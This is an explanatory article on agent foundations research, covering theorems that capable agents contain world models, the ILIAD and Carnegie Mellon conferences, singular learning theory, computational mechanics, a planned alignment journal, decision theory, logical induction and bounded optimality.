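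If p is 0.3, the chance of at most 14 successes in 50 tries is 0.447, and the chance of at most 15 is 0.569. A perfect agent therefore bets on "more than k" up to k = 14 and on "at most k" from k = 15. The observer sees the switch at 15 and estimates p as 15/50, or 0.30. In general the switch comes at the median number of successes, which is never more than one away from 50p. An agent with δ = 0.5 may take the worse alternative as long as it is at least half as likely as the better one. It can switch at 14, 15 or 16, so the estimate is between 0.28 and 0.32.

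Fifty tries make a goal of depth 101, with one step for the first action and two for each try. At depths 101 and 1,001, the error limit stated earlier has these values:

| Agent's success, relative to the best possible | True probability p | Largest error at depth 101 | Largest error at depth 1,001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 0.5 | 0.075 | 0.024 |
| 90 per cent | 0.01 | 0.015 | 0.005 |
| 10 per cent | 0.5 | 0.224 | 0.071 |
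| 10 per cent | 0.01 | 0.044 | 0.014 |

Making goals ten times as deep reduces the limit by a factor of about three. Even an agent that does a tenth as well as it could must carry fairly accurate information if it does so on very deep goals. But for an event with a probability of one in a hundred, the limit at depth 101 is larger than the probability itself, so the agent's choices may be the same as if the event never happened. The limit is also looser than it needs to be. For the agent above with δ = 0.5, it is 0.092, although the agent's switch can't put the estimate off by more than 0.02. Richens and colleagues derived the limit from an inequality that holds for any distribution with a given mean and variance, and they found a much smaller error for nearly perfect agents.

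To prove that choices made for one-step goals reveal nothing, they start from a world in which all actions have the same effects. Every action is then equally good for any immediate goal, so every pattern of choices is optimal, whatever the probabilities are. An observer who sees the agent's choices can't rule out that the agent is in this world, and so can't rule out any value of p. Such an agent therefore doesn't need a model, though it may still have one.

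To test the method, Richens and colleagues built a random world with 20 states and five actions and trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience. With 10,000 steps, the average error of the recovered probabilities was 0.066 at depth 10 and 0.031 at depth 600. With 500 steps, it stayed near 0.155 even at the greatest depths, presumably because the agents had learned little. The method worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which meant the theorem guaranteed nothing about any of them. However, each agent learned an explicit model from its experience and planned with it, so the experiment shows that the method can recover an existing model from behaviour but doesn't test whether agents trained without a model acquire one.

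### What the fellows added

Santiago Cifuentes, in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, first let the agent act at random. This creates a problem for the observer, because an agent that tosses a fair coin between the two alternatives always has at least half the best possible chance of success. It would therefore pass as competent with δ = 0.5 while revealing nothing. Cifuentes requires δ to be less than 0.5 and looks at which first action is more probable instead of which one the agent takes. The limit on the error becomes

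√( 2p(1 − p)L / m ) + 2L/(3m) + 1/m, where L = ln( 2(1 − δ) / (1 − 2δ) )

and m is the number of tries. For an even chance and an agent with δ = 0.1, this gives 0.121 at depth 101 and 0.032 at depth 1,001, compared with 0.075 and 0.024 for an agent that never randomises. An agent can hide some of what it would otherwise reveal by randomising, but the amount it can hide shrinks as its goals get longer.

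Cifuentes then showed that the same limit holds when the agent sees only partial or unreliable signs of the true state, even in a world where all states look alike. Cifuentes attributes this to how little the test goals require. An agent that wanders at random will eventually reach s and try a there often enough, without ever knowing where it is. The only decision that matters is the first one, where the agent bets on "at most k" or "more than k". The goals refer to true states, so an agent can achieve one without being able to tell that it has.

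Cifuentes also notes that the result would fail if the goals referred to what the agent observes, because an agent in a world where everything looks alike could then be perfect and know nothing about the hidden probabilities. The proof also relies on unlimited time, and the theorem might be false if slow success counted for less. In *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, Goyal and Yadav consider agents that can't see everything, and they recover a model of what the agent will observe. This requires restarting the world and returning the agent to roughly the same situation many times, which is easier in a simulator than outside one.

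The remaining improvement is to the questions the observer asks. The "at most k" goals allow an enormous number of alternative sequences, but Cifuentes showed that two are enough. The observer asks the agent to choose between getting s′ on a single try and avoiding it on several tries in a row. When p is 0.3, the chance of avoiding s′ three times running is 0.343, and four times running 0.240. A perfect agent therefore changes its choice between three and four tries, and from that switch alone the observer learns that p is between 0.276 and 0.318. As the goal depth n grows, the error shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n, faster than the 1/√n of the original bound. Richens and colleagues had used similar goals in their experiments, but with weaker guarantees.

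All these results need an agent that accepts many different goals. Harwood, Faustino and Altair asked what can be learned from an agent with only one. According to their informal account, *How much information does an optimal policy contain about its environment?*, their result holds for every reward except a constant one, and for total, average or discounted reward. An agent's policy for a single goal can't reveal a whole world model. In a world with 20 states and five actions, a rule that assigns one action to each state carries at most about 46 bits (20 × log₂ 5), while the world has 1,900 independent probabilities. The agent in the 2025 theorem reveals them all because the observer can keep giving it new goals.

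### The agent structure problem

None of these theorems describes a system's internal structure, so they leave the agent structure problem open. A system built like an agent would have parts that represent the world, hold goals and search for good actions. According to *Dovetail's agent foundations fellowship talks & discussion*, three of the five talks that the first cohort and Altair planned for the end of their term were about this problem or a closely related one.

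The standard counterexample is a lookup table that lists the right action for every possible history. It would behave exactly like an agent without doing any planning. Richens and colleagues make no assumptions in their 2025 theorem about how the agent works, so the table would meet the theorem's conditions and "contain" a world model in their sense. The usual reply is that such a table would be absurdly large. If an agent receives one of ten signals at each of 20 steps, the table needs 10²⁰ rows, one for each possible history, while a program that calculates the right action can be short. So the fellows look for theorems in which a limit on the system's size rules out the table. Cross's claim that robust finite policies must have some structure is presumably a result of this kind, because a small system that copes with many situations can't have a separate entry for each.

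A limit on size excludes the table, but it doesn't show that what remains is an agent. There is no agreed definition of agent-like structure, and a short program could be a bundle of tricks with no single goal. Dovetail's *Our research agenda* acknowledges that its problems lack clear criteria for success, and treats finding the definitions as part of the work. It also says the group is betting that safety depends largely on general properties of a system's design, such as how strongly it optimises and how close it is to an ideal agent, that mathematics can establish these properties better than experiments on existing models, and that the conclusions will apply to the AI systems people build.

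### Trained neural networks

We can infer more about trained networks from the 2025 theorem than from the older results. If a network is competent in the required sense, its choices determine a world model, and since its internal activations determine its choices, the activations must also contain the information in that model. This gives some support to researchers who look for world models inside networks. Richens and colleagues also take the theorem to rule out general AI without a world model, a possibility the roboticist Rodney Brooks suggested when he proposed that the world is its own best model.

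It is doubtful that any real network meets the condition, which covers every goal up to a given depth. Richens and colleagues reply that the proof uses only a small set of goals, and that their method worked on agents that failed at some of them. But those agents acted in an environment with only 20 states and had explicit models. For large networks trained without a model, the theorem is a reason to expect world models, but evidence that they exist has to come from elsewhere.

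A deeper objection is that the test questions in effect ask for the probabilities, since an agent must know roughly how probable an event is to always choose correctly between "at most 14 times" and "more than 14 times". Cifuentes comes close to saying this when he observes that the agent needs only the arithmetic to decide which alternative is likelier. Richens and colleagues think that many other sets of simple tasks would also be enough, though they have proved it only for goals of this family. If this also holds for tasks that people actually train networks on, the objection will lose most of its force.

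The assumption that every state is reachable from every other is also a problem for safety. The proof recovers each probability by having the agent repeat an action many times, so it doesn't apply to the accidents that matter most, which are irreversible ones such as a robot falling down a lift shaft.

Recovering a whole model by questioning would be slow as well. A world with 20 states and five actions has 2,000 transitions, and each takes about six well-chosen questions at depth 101, or about 12,000 in all. A world with a million states and ten actions has 10¹³ transitions. Richens and colleagues list scalable methods as future work, and they hope that people could use a recovered model to check a capable system's plans. They also offer a variant for recovering the network's own beliefs, which can be wrong. It assumes that the network acts consistently with some internal model and recovers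 that model, so it no longer proves that the network has one.

A model recovered this way is also incomplete, because it predicts what follows an action but may not show which of two simultaneous features causes the other. Richens and Tom Everitt had earlier proved that agents able to adapt to changes in their environment must have causal knowledge, and one of Dovetail's fellows wrote a detailed guide to the proof.

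The 2025 theorem also doesn't establish what a network's goals are, because the observer supplies every goal. To learn about a network's own goals, Dovetail would need an answer to the agent structure problem.

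## The ILIAD conferences, 2024 to 2026

The ILIAD conferences in Berkeley bring together a hundred or more researchers who take a mathematical approach to alignment. They are larger and broader than Dovetail, which has room for only a handful of people, all studying the structure of agents, whereas agent foundations is just one of the conferences' subjects. Gietelink Oldenziel, who had argued in the 2023 dialogue for betting on a broad range of specific projects, announced the first conference with Ammann in June 2024. The Iliad Project, the nonprofit that organises the series, also runs smaller events.

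### Three summers at Lighthaven

Iliad has held every conference in the series at Lighthaven. The first ran from 28 August to 3 September 2024. *Announcing ILIAD* gave a target of more than 100 participants, and about 120 came (Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel 2025, *Proceedings of ILIAD*). The second, called ODYSSEY, ran from 25 to 29 August 2025. *Announcing ILIAD2* repeated the target, and after the event the conference website still described a meeting of "100+" people. (Longterm Wiki's *ILIAD Conference on AI Safety and Governance* has a copy of the site, but wrongly treats ILIAD as an acronym for "Interagency Leaders in AI and Defense".) So attendance probably changed little from 2024 to 2025.

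According to *Announcing*, Iliad planned for 150 to 200 people at the third conference, AENEID, from 3 to 7 August 2026. That would be at least a quarter more than in 2024, but the figure was published before the event and does not show how many people came. *Announcing* also lists a three-week taught course at Lighthaven, due to start the following Monday.

Tickets were free for all three conferences, and people could ask for help with travel and accommodation, though Iliad warned in 2025 and 2026 that it might not be able to help everyone. In 2024 some participants could stay in shared rooms at the venue, Lighthaven. The Iliad Project has financial supporters, but its conference announcements don't name them or say what the events cost. An organiser told one disappointed applicant that there were many more applications than places. Applying for a free conference requires little commitment,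 so this is weaker evidence of demand than the 14 applications for Dovetail's first fellowship, which involved months of work.

### How the unconference works

ILIAD is an unconference, so participants propose and lead most of the sessions. In 2024 the organisers also ran five workshop tracks for people who didn't want to plan their own week, and each track had a leader:

| Track | Leader | Subject |
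|---|---|---|
| Computational mechanics | Paul Riechers | How complex systems store and process information |
| Singular learning theory | Jesse Hoogland | The geometry of learning in neural networks |
| Agent foundations | Daniel Herrmann | How agents reason, cooperate, believe and desire |
| Causal incentives | Tom Everitt | Causal models of agents and their incentives |
| How It All Fits Together | John Wentworth | Where the field came from and where it is going |

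Participants could follow any number of tracks, including none. Someone might attend Herrmann's workshop in the morning and lead a discussion of their own unfinished proof in the afternoon.

This format suits a field without an agreed paradigm, since no committee has to decide in advance which questions matter. It also lets senior academics teach their own subject without switching fields. Ammann had argued in 2023 that finding such people takes conferences and personal networks. The speakers in 2024 included James Crutchfield, the pioneer of computational mechanics, and Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne. Both work on prediction and learning, so their presence strengthened theoretical alignment but added no one to agent foundations in the narrow sense.

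### Agent foundations' share of the programme

In 2024 the organisers advertised singular learning theory, agent foundations, causal incentives and computational mechanics as topics, with more to be announced. In 2025 they added "safety-by-debate" and scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI systems on work that people can't easily check themselves. They advertised the same six topics in 2026.

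Counting topics or tracks gives only a crude estimate of agent foundations' share of the conferences. It had one of the five tracks in 2024, but Everitt's track was also about agents, and Wentworth's own research is on natural latents. The share can also be estimated from the people named. Of the 11 speakers confirmed when *Announcing ILIAD* appeared, three (Garrabrant, Kosoy and Wentworth) work on agent foundations, or four if Everitt counts. Of the 14 attendees named on the 2025 website, Wentworth and Andrew Critch, who has written on the boundaries between agents and their surroundings, clearly belong, and a generous count might include four.

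Both counts miss the sessions that participants organised themselves. Abram Demski and Sam Eisenstat were not on the 2025 list, yet both wrote papers for that conference. A fifth of the programme is a reasonable guess for 2024, and the 2025 share was probably about the same or a little lower. A fifth of 120 people is 24, not far from the 35 or so whom Udell, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2025), in *Announcing*, expected at Iliad's separate agent foundations conference at Carnegie Mellon in March 2026.

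The other two subjects with several well-known speakers were singular learning theory and computational mechanics. The main organisations working on them are Timaeus, where Hoogland works, and Simplex, where Riechers works with Adam Shai. Gietelink Oldenziel observed that both organisations treat alignment as a fundamental science, each building on a mathematical framework inherited from a senior figure, Sumio Watanabe for Timaeus and Crutchfield for Simplex.

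### Singular learning theory

Suppose that a learner has seen n examples and is using a model with d adjustable parameters. It begins with some weight on every possible setting of the parameters. The free energy, F, is minus the logarithm of the probability that this whole weighted collection of settings gives to the data, so a lower F means that the model accounts for the data better. Statisticians have an old approximation for it:

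F ≈ nL + (d/2) log n

L is the average loss per example at the best setting, and the second term is a penalty for each parameter. The approximation assumes there is a single best setting and that the loss rises in every direction away from it.

Neural networks break this assumption. Take a tiny network that multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂. Only the product matters. If the right product is zero, every setting with w₁ = 0 or w₂ = 0 is equally good, and the best settings form two crossing lines instead of a point. Watanabe proved a formula that also covers such cases:

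F = nL + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a remainder that stays bounded as n grows

The learning coefficient λ is at most d/2 under the usual conditions. For ordinary models it equals d/2, which recovers the old approximation. The number m adds a smaller correction.

The learning coefficient, λ, describes how the share of settings whose loss is within ε of the best shrinks as ε gets smaller, roughly in proportion to ε^λ. For an ordinary model with two parameters and an excess loss of w₁² + w₂², these settings fill a disc of area πε, so λ is 1. The tiny network also has two parameters, but its excess loss is w₁²w₂² and its λ is only 1/2, with m = 2, so it behaves as if it had one parameter. If both weights lie between −1 and 1 and ε is 0.0001, about 5.6 per cent of the network's settings are within ε of the best, compared with about 0.008 per cent for the ordinary model.

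The formula describes a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity that changes as data accumulates. Suppose one group of settings has a loss 0.01 per example higher than another, but a learning coefficient lower by 10. Ignoring the smaller terms, the less accurate group has the lower free energy as long as 0.01n is less than 10 log n, which holds up to about 9,100 examples. After that, the more accurate group has the lower free energy. A learner that follows the formula can therefore switch abruptly from a rough, simple solution to an accurate, complicated one. The hope for safety is that researchers could detect such changes inside a network as it trains, including ones that don't yet show in its behaviour.

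Jesse Hoogland, George Wang and colleagues looked for stages of this kind in *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* (2024). They trained a small two-layer transformer, the type of network used in language models, and repeatedly estimated the learning coefficient near its current setting by sampling nearby settings. They divided the training run into stages at the points where the estimates levelled off. The stages matched changes in what the network could do. It first learned which tokens tend to follow which, then common phrases, and later how to continue a pattern that had appeared earlier in the text.

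This is encouraging, but Watanabe's theorem is about a Bayesian learner that weighs all parameter settings at once, while engineers train networks by gradient descent, which follows a single path. There is no general proof that free energy predicts where that path goes. The estimates also depend on how the sampling is done, and a two-layer network is much simpler than a frontier model.

Import AI (2026), a newsletter, reported in June that Timaeus, the group behind much of this work, had formed a nonprofit called Sequent with researchers from the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute. Its founders doubt that experimental programmes at AI companies will give confidence, before anyone trains a superintelligent system, that things will go well. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, has worked on debate, another of ILIAD's topics. The combination is therefore close to the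 one ILIAD had been advertising since 2025, although agent foundations has no obvious place in it.

### Computational mechanics

Computational mechanics studies what an observer must remember to predict a process as well as possible. For example, a process might emit a 0, then a 1, then the result of a fair coin toss, and repeat these three steps forever. The observer knows this rule but doesn't know which step the sequence started on.

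Before seeing anything, the observer gives each step a probability of one third. If the first symbol is a 0, it came either from the fixed 0 (probability 1/3) or from the coin (1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6). The fixed 0 is twice as likely, so there is a two-thirds chance that the fixed 1 comes next and a one-third chance that the cycle is about to start again. The observer's probabilities for the hidden step are called a belief state. Each new symbol changes them:

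| Symbols seen so far | Fixed 0 is next | Fixed 1 is next | Coin toss is next | Chance that the next symbol is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

In three of the five rows, the next symbol has an even chance of being 1, but the probabilities for later symbols differ. After 0, 1 the observer knows that a coin toss comes next and that a 0 must follow it. After 1, 0 the symbol following the next one could be either. An observer who remembered only the chance for the next symbol would lose information needed a step later. Crutchfield's central result is that the best predictor with the least memory distinguishes two histories exactly when they imply different probabilities for the whole future. Here it needs seven states, the five in the table and two for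 an observer who is sure that the fixed 0 or the fixed 1 comes next.

The theory concerns ideal predictors, and it is an open question whether trained networks work this way. A transformer can look back at all the earlier symbols for each prediction, so it could in principle predict without forming a belief state. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Adam Shai, Sarah Marzen, Riechers, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues tested this by training a small transformer to predict a process with three hidden states. A belief state assigns a probability to each hidden state, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle, where the belief states of this process form a fractal. Shai and colleagues fitted a linear map from the network's internal activations to the belief states, and the mapped activations reproduced the fractal. On a second process, they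 found that the network also distinguished belief states that give the same prediction for the next symbol.

The network had never seen the hidden states, so it had acquired this information by learning to predict. But the researchers had designed the processes and knew which belief states to look for, whereas nobody has a list of the hidden states behind English text. Also, finding information with a linear map doesn't show that the network uses it.

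This work is clearly useful to Dovetail's fellows. The theorem by Richens and colleagues recovers a world model from an agent's choices, while Shai and colleagues found something like a world model inside a network, which is evidence the theorem can't provide. That may be why Cymbalista spent a Dovetail fellowship on an explainer of computational mechanics. But a predictor has no goals, so belief states alone can't show whether a system is built like an agent.

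### The proceedings

Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel wanted the conferences to leave a written record. They thought that academics often find alignment research sloppy and ignorant of earlier work, that alignment researchers often find academia slow and unwilling to face hard problems, and that there is substantial truth in both complaints. They started a small trial at the first ILIAD because game theory and cybernetics had each gained from an early conference followed by a journal.

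The first issue contained nine workshop papers. It took more than eight months, which its editors called "silly". They had randomly assigned each author two other submissions to review, so people often reviewed work outside their expertise. They were satisfied with the number and quality of the papers, but planned to finish the second issue in two months or less. This time they would pay reviewers and publish submissions during review. They would also print a second abstract with each accepted paper, in which a reviewer explains the paper's strengths, weaknesses and likely readers.

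The ODYSSEY proceedings used OpenReview, a refereeing website used by many machine-learning conferences. *An Alignment Journal* describes the experiment. Reviewers would receive $200 for a useful review, $400 for an excellent one and another $100 for writing the abstract, which came to about $850 per paper. The first reports arrived promptly, but reviewers were slow to answer authors after the conference. The editors had worried that authors and reviewers would quarrel over the abstracts, but they rarely did.

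The editors later reprinted three of these reviewer abstracts as examples. One paper was about neural networks with random weights, and another was about how a model's abilities grow with its size. The third, by Demski, was older-style agent foundations and continued the work on self-modifying agents that Demski had hoped to fund after leaving MIRI.

In a standard example, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100, and if it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average. Once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses $100, so an agent that updates on what it sees will refuse. An agent that considers this before the toss has a reason to rewrite itself into one that pays. Under updateless decision theory,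 proposed by Wei Dai, the agent follows whichever policy looked best before it saw anything, so it has no such reason to rewrite itself.

Demski tried to prove that an updateless agent will not want to modify itself, at least in "fair" problems, which penalise an agent only for its pattern of decisions. Earlier proofs relied on assumptions that Demski found too strong. The new approach lets the agent send messages to itself at other times, which gives it less reason to modify itself. The first theorem is that, in certain fair problems, an updateless agent that trusts itself to follow its own advice never strictly prefers to modify itself. The second gives conditions under which this trust is self-fulfilling.

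Herrmann, who had led the agent foundations track the year before, wrote the reviewer abstract. Herrmann thought the definition of fairness might matter more than the theorems, because agreeing on it would help people compare decision theories. Herrmann also warned that the theorems still need strong assumptions, that the agent's copies must recognise each other and coordinate, and that the framework is tailored to updateless theories. The abstract is more informative than a bare acceptance, and it suggests that few people are qualified to review such a paper.

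*Research Reflections*, a post that is almost certainly Demski's because it describes the same paper, is the most hopeful account of the 2025 conference. It recounts a decade of watching research partnerships in AI safety drift apart, and a feeling that this changed in 2025, first at the Carnegie Mellon conference and then in writing for ILIAD. Ideas from Garrabrant and Critch that had seemed merely interesting became useful in a proof. Eisenstat's ODYSSEY paper, *Condensation*, had a similar effect, because its mathematics extended Wentworth's work on natural latents even though Eisenstat disagreed with some of Wentworth's philosophy. Another participant, Steve Petersen, was excited about uniting several theories of abstraction.

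One would expect researchers to begin building on each other's work in a revival. However, the post describes the convergence as a personal impression, and most of it was among colleagues who had known each other for years. An organiser commented that ILIAD began from a sense that research directions had more in common than people assumed, so the organisers were hoping to find convergence.

### The journal

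The proceedings led to plans for a permanent journal called *Alignment*. Its managing editors, Dan MacKinlay and Jess Riedel, announced it in an earlier post also titled *An Alignment Journal*, and described the ILIAD conferences as a precursor. Hutter, Irving, Scott Aaronson and Victoria Krakovna agreed to advise them. The editors had philanthropic funding for the first year and expected to open for submissions in April 2026 at the earliest. They hoped eventually to publish papers about a month after submission.

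The journal's plans are more expensive than the trial. The editors proposed paying $500 to $2,000 for a review and thought an average of about $3,000 per paper was reasonable, since a typical research paper costs far more than that to produce. In one possible scheme, an excellent review of a 20-page paper would earn $1,500 if it arrived two weeks early and the reviewer also wrote the abstract. Some reviewers, such as government employees, can't accept payment. The editors also admitted that outsiders might see the payments as a way for researchers to pocket charitable money.

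The editors listed the theory of agents first among the journal's subjects, ahead of formal safety proofs, learning theory and scalable oversight. This could help people like Dovetail's fellows, whose work is too technical for a forum and unsuited to a machine-learning conference. It would help less with early research whose concepts are still unclear. One commenter asked whether the journal would take speculative philosophy that even its author had not settled, and argued that most of the key questions in alignment are like this. A member of the journal's team replied that reviewers might not be able to improve such work, and that seeming even slightly unrigorous could hurt a new mathematical journal, but added that there was no point in starting one that excluded the work that mattered. The commenter doubted that their best example of such work could ever appear in a journal.

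## The Agent Foundations conferences at Carnegie Mellon

The Agent Foundations conferences at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh are small five-day meetings that deal only with agency. The 2025 conference ran from 3 to 7 March and had places for 30 to 40 people. Iliad scheduled the next one for 2 to 6 March 2026 and expected about 35 people.

*Announcing*, Iliad's call for the 2026 meeting, describes that meeting as the third in the series. The first was almost certainly in 2023, because someone planning to attend in 2025 wrote that the 2023 conference had been great, and a meeting in 2024 would have made the 2026 one the fourth. The organisers' later calls don't give the first meeting's month or venue, so it may not have been in Pittsburgh. If the 2023 date is right, the series is older than ILIAD and began while MIRI still had its agent foundations team.

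### Getting in and paying for it

The 2025 programme had talks and breakout sessions. The organisers also asked for papers, due two weeks before the meeting. Attendance was free and included lunch and dinner, but the organisers couldn't help with travel or accommodation, so attendees from Europe had to pay for a flight and most of a week in a hotel. These costs favoured people with a salary, a grant or a university travel budget. Several of the field's most experienced researchers had lost their MIRI salaries less than a year earlier.

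Everyone applies through the same form. A local student who was interested in AI safety but had nothing to contribute yet asked whether to apply for 2026. Iliad encouraged the student to apply but said that space was limited and it couldn't promise anything. It gave no selection criteria. Applicants had to decide five weeks before the 2025 meeting, which is short notice for anyone who needs a visa, and seven weeks before the 2026 meeting.

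The organisers did not name a host department or a funder in either year. Some of the money may have come from Richard Ngo, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI, who reported a grant to Gietelink Oldenziel in *My 2025 donations so far*. Ngo had become more sceptical of conferences in general, wondering whether people got value from them or went mainly to feel high-status, but he worried less about agent foundations conferences. Gietelink Oldenziel also organises the Berkeley meetings, so the grant may not have been for the Pittsburgh conferences.

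The meetings seem to have left no proceedings or recordings. The best evidence of their results is Demski's account of how the 2025 meeting contributed to a paper for ILIAD, a larger conference. If that is typical, the meetings' results appear in ILIAD's proceedings and are hard to count.

### Two lists of topics

The organisers suggested 17 topics for 2025 and six for 2026. Most of the shorter list has an obvious ancestor in the longer one:

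| 2026 topic | Closest topics in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Decision theory | Causal, evidential and logical decision theory; updateless decision theory; logical counterfactuals |
| Learning theory | Infra-Bayesian learning theory |
| Abstractions and world models | Natural abstraction hypothesis; abstraction boundaries; multi-level world models |
| Causality | Logical causality |
| Logical induction | Logical inductors and reflective reasoning |
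| Bounded optimality | Bounded decision-making and resource-limited reasoning |
| None | Embedded agency; reflective stability; inner alignment; game theory; coordination and acausal trade; ontological crises; reasoning under uncertainty |

Some of the 2025 topics have names unfamiliar to outsiders. Infra-Bayesianism is Kosoy's theory of learning for agents whose hypotheses can't include the true world. Acausal trade is cooperation between agents that can't communicate and must rely on reasoning about what the other would do. An ontological crisis happens when an agent learns that the concepts that define its goals don't match the world.

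It would be a mistake to read much into the missing topics, since neither list was meant to be complete and people can hardly discuss decision theory for real machines without discussing embedded agency. But the 2026 list is closer to an academic journal's contents page. Learning theory and causality are established subjects with researchers outside agent foundations. In 2023, a participant in *What's next for the field of Agent Foundations* most wanted to know whether the field should keep its idiosyncratic form or start to look like an ordinary academic one, and the 2026 list leans towards the second.

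Inner alignment, the problem of a trained system acquiring aims that its makers did not intend, was the only topic in 2025 with "alignment" in its name, and it has since been dropped. One commenter on the 2023 dialogue would have approved, having compared agent foundations to climate science, where people may enter the field to reduce harm but spend their days trying to understand the climate, and journals don't reject papers for lacking an obvious use. A participant in the dialogue had seen people become absorbed in the puzzles of agency with no way of connecting them to AI risk. A five-day meeting on pure theory suits the kind of work the commenter described, but it is also where the problem the participant saw is most likely to occur.

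Decision theory, logical induction and bounded optimality are on both lists in some form. All three belong to what MacDermott calls the normative side of the field, which is about the principles an ideal agent should follow. Work on abstractions and world models is mostly descriptive and concerns the properties real agents tend to have.

### Decision theory and Newcomb's problem

The standard test case is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969 and credited to the physicist William Newcomb. A small box contains $1,000, and a large, closed box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take only the large box or take both. A predictor that is right 99 per cent of the time has already guessed the agent's choice. It put the $1,000,000 in the large box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and otherwise left the box empty.

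Causal decision theory evaluates a choice only by its effects. The agent's choice can't change whether the million is already in the large box. If the probability that it is there is q, the large box alone is worth $1,000,000q on average and both boxes are worth $1,000,000q + $1,000. Taking both is better by $1,000 whatever q is, so the agent takes both.

Evidential decision theory treats an agent's choice as evidence about the rest of the world. If the agent takes only the large box, the predictor probably expected this, so the choice is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Taking both boxes is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000. The agent therefore takes only the large box, and would do so with any predictor that is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time.

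Updateless decision theory, which picks the policy that looked best in advance, gives the same answer here for a different reason. The predictor responds to the agent's policy, and taking one box earns $990,000 on average, while taking both earns $11,000. Updateless and evidential decision theory give different answers when both boxes are transparent and the predictor fills the large box only if it expects the agent to take that box alone on seeing it full.

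An evidential agent that sees the million already knows it is there, so its choice gives it no new evidence. The two boxes together contain $1,001,000 and the large box alone contains $1,000,000, so the agent takes both, as a causal agent would. The predictor foresees this 99 times in 100 and leaves the large box empty, so these agents average $11,000. An updateless agent that sees the million takes only the large box. It finds that box full 99 per cent of the time and takes the small box when the large one is empty, averaging $990,010.

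| Theory | Closed large box | Transparent large box, seen full | Average winnings, closed | Average winnings, transparent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Takes both | Takes both | $11,000 | $11,000 |
| Evidential | Takes the large box | Takes both | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| Updateless | Takes the large box | Takes the large box | $990,000 | $990,010 |

Defenders of causal decision theory are not persuaded by the winnings. They say that the predictor pays people for being irrational, and that someone who can see both sums gains nothing by leaving $1,000 behind. But a causal agent that learned about the closed-box game before the predictor studied it would gain $979,000 on average by turning itself into an agent that takes one box. It would have a reason to abandon its own theory, which is the failure that researchers who study reflective stability try to rule out.

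The evidential theory also has a problem case. Suppose a gene causes both a liking for cigarettes and lung cancer, and smoking itself is harmless. A simple evidential agent refuses to smoke because smoking would be evidence that it has the gene, even though refusing can't change its genes. The usual defence is that an agent who notices its liking for cigarettes already has this evidence, so smoking adds none.

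Updateless decision theory gets good results in these examples partly because the examples specify what the predictor does. In general, an updateless agent faces the five-and-ten problem again, because it must work out what else would be different if its own program gave a different output, and there is no agreed way to do that. Demski and Garrabrant call agents like AIXI "dualistic", and a predictor that reads the agent itself violates that dualism. An embedded agent has to decide whether to count the causal, evidential or logical consequences of its choices.

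### Logical induction

A program that predicts another program, or itself, needs beliefs about mathematical facts that it hasn't had time to prove. Ordinary probability theory can't represent such beliefs, because it requires certainty about every logical truth. Arithmetic determines whether the 10³⁰th decimal digit of π is a 7, so an ideal Bayesian should already know the answer, but a sensible person who hasn't calculated the digit would put the chance at about 10 per cent.

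Garrabrant, Critch, Soares and two colleagues at MIRI proposed a standard for such beliefs in 2016. They imagined a market in mathematical sentences, where one share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence turns out to be true. The price of the share is the reasoner's probability that the sentence is true. A trader is any program that decides what to buy and sell each day, with a running time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days. A trader exploits the market if its losses can never exceed some fixed sum while its gains can grow without limit. A logical inductor is a way of setting prices that no trader can exploit.

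Suppose a new sentence each day states that some distant digit of π is a 7, a computer later checks each one, and one in ten is true. If the market kept pricing these sentences at 15 cents, a trader could sell one share of each. It would keep 15 cents nine times in ten and lose 85 cents the other time, for an average gain of 5 cents a share. If it carefully limited its open bets, it would exploit the market. A logical inductor's prices must therefore approach 10 cents, unless there is a quick way to tell which sentences are true.

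Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable logical inductor exists. They also proved that any logical inductor's degree of belief in each sentence converges to a limit, and that these limits obey the laws of probability. The limit is 1 for provable sentences, 0 for refutable ones, and strictly in between for sentences that can't be proved or refuted. If a fast program can write out an endless list of theorems, one a day, the inductor learns to believe each theorem with a degree close to 1 by the day it appears, even when the proofs are far too long to have been found by then.

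These guarantees concern the long run and don't determine a given sentence's price on a given day. The known algorithm is also far too slow to use. Nor does a logical inductor solve the problem of the agent choosing between the five and the ten. If the agent almost never takes the five, almost no bets about the result of taking it are ever settled, so a trader has little chance to correct a silly belief about that result.

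### Bounded optimality

Logical inductors have limited time to think, but the definition sets no price on thinking. Bounded optimality does. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian developed the idea in the 1990s. Fix a machine M, a class of environments E and a measure of success U. A program is bounded optimal if, running on M in E, it has an expected U at least as high as that of any other program M can run:

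best program = argmax over programs l that fit on M of V(l, M, E, U)

V is the expected success of program l, including any loss from being slow. Bounded optimality means running the program with the highest V, whereas in the usual theory of rational choice the goal is the best action, regardless of the computation needed to find it.

Suppose a correct answer is worth 100 points, minus 8 for every second the machine takes, and a wrong answer is worth nothing. An exact method takes ten seconds and is always right, so it scores 20. A rule of thumb takes one second and is right 70 per cent of the time, so it averages 64.4. A rough search takes three seconds and is right 90 per cent of the time, so it averages 68.4. If these are the only programs available, the rough search is bounded optimal, even though it makes mistakes. On a machine ten times faster, the exact method scores 92 and the search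 averages 87.8, so the best program depends on the hardware.

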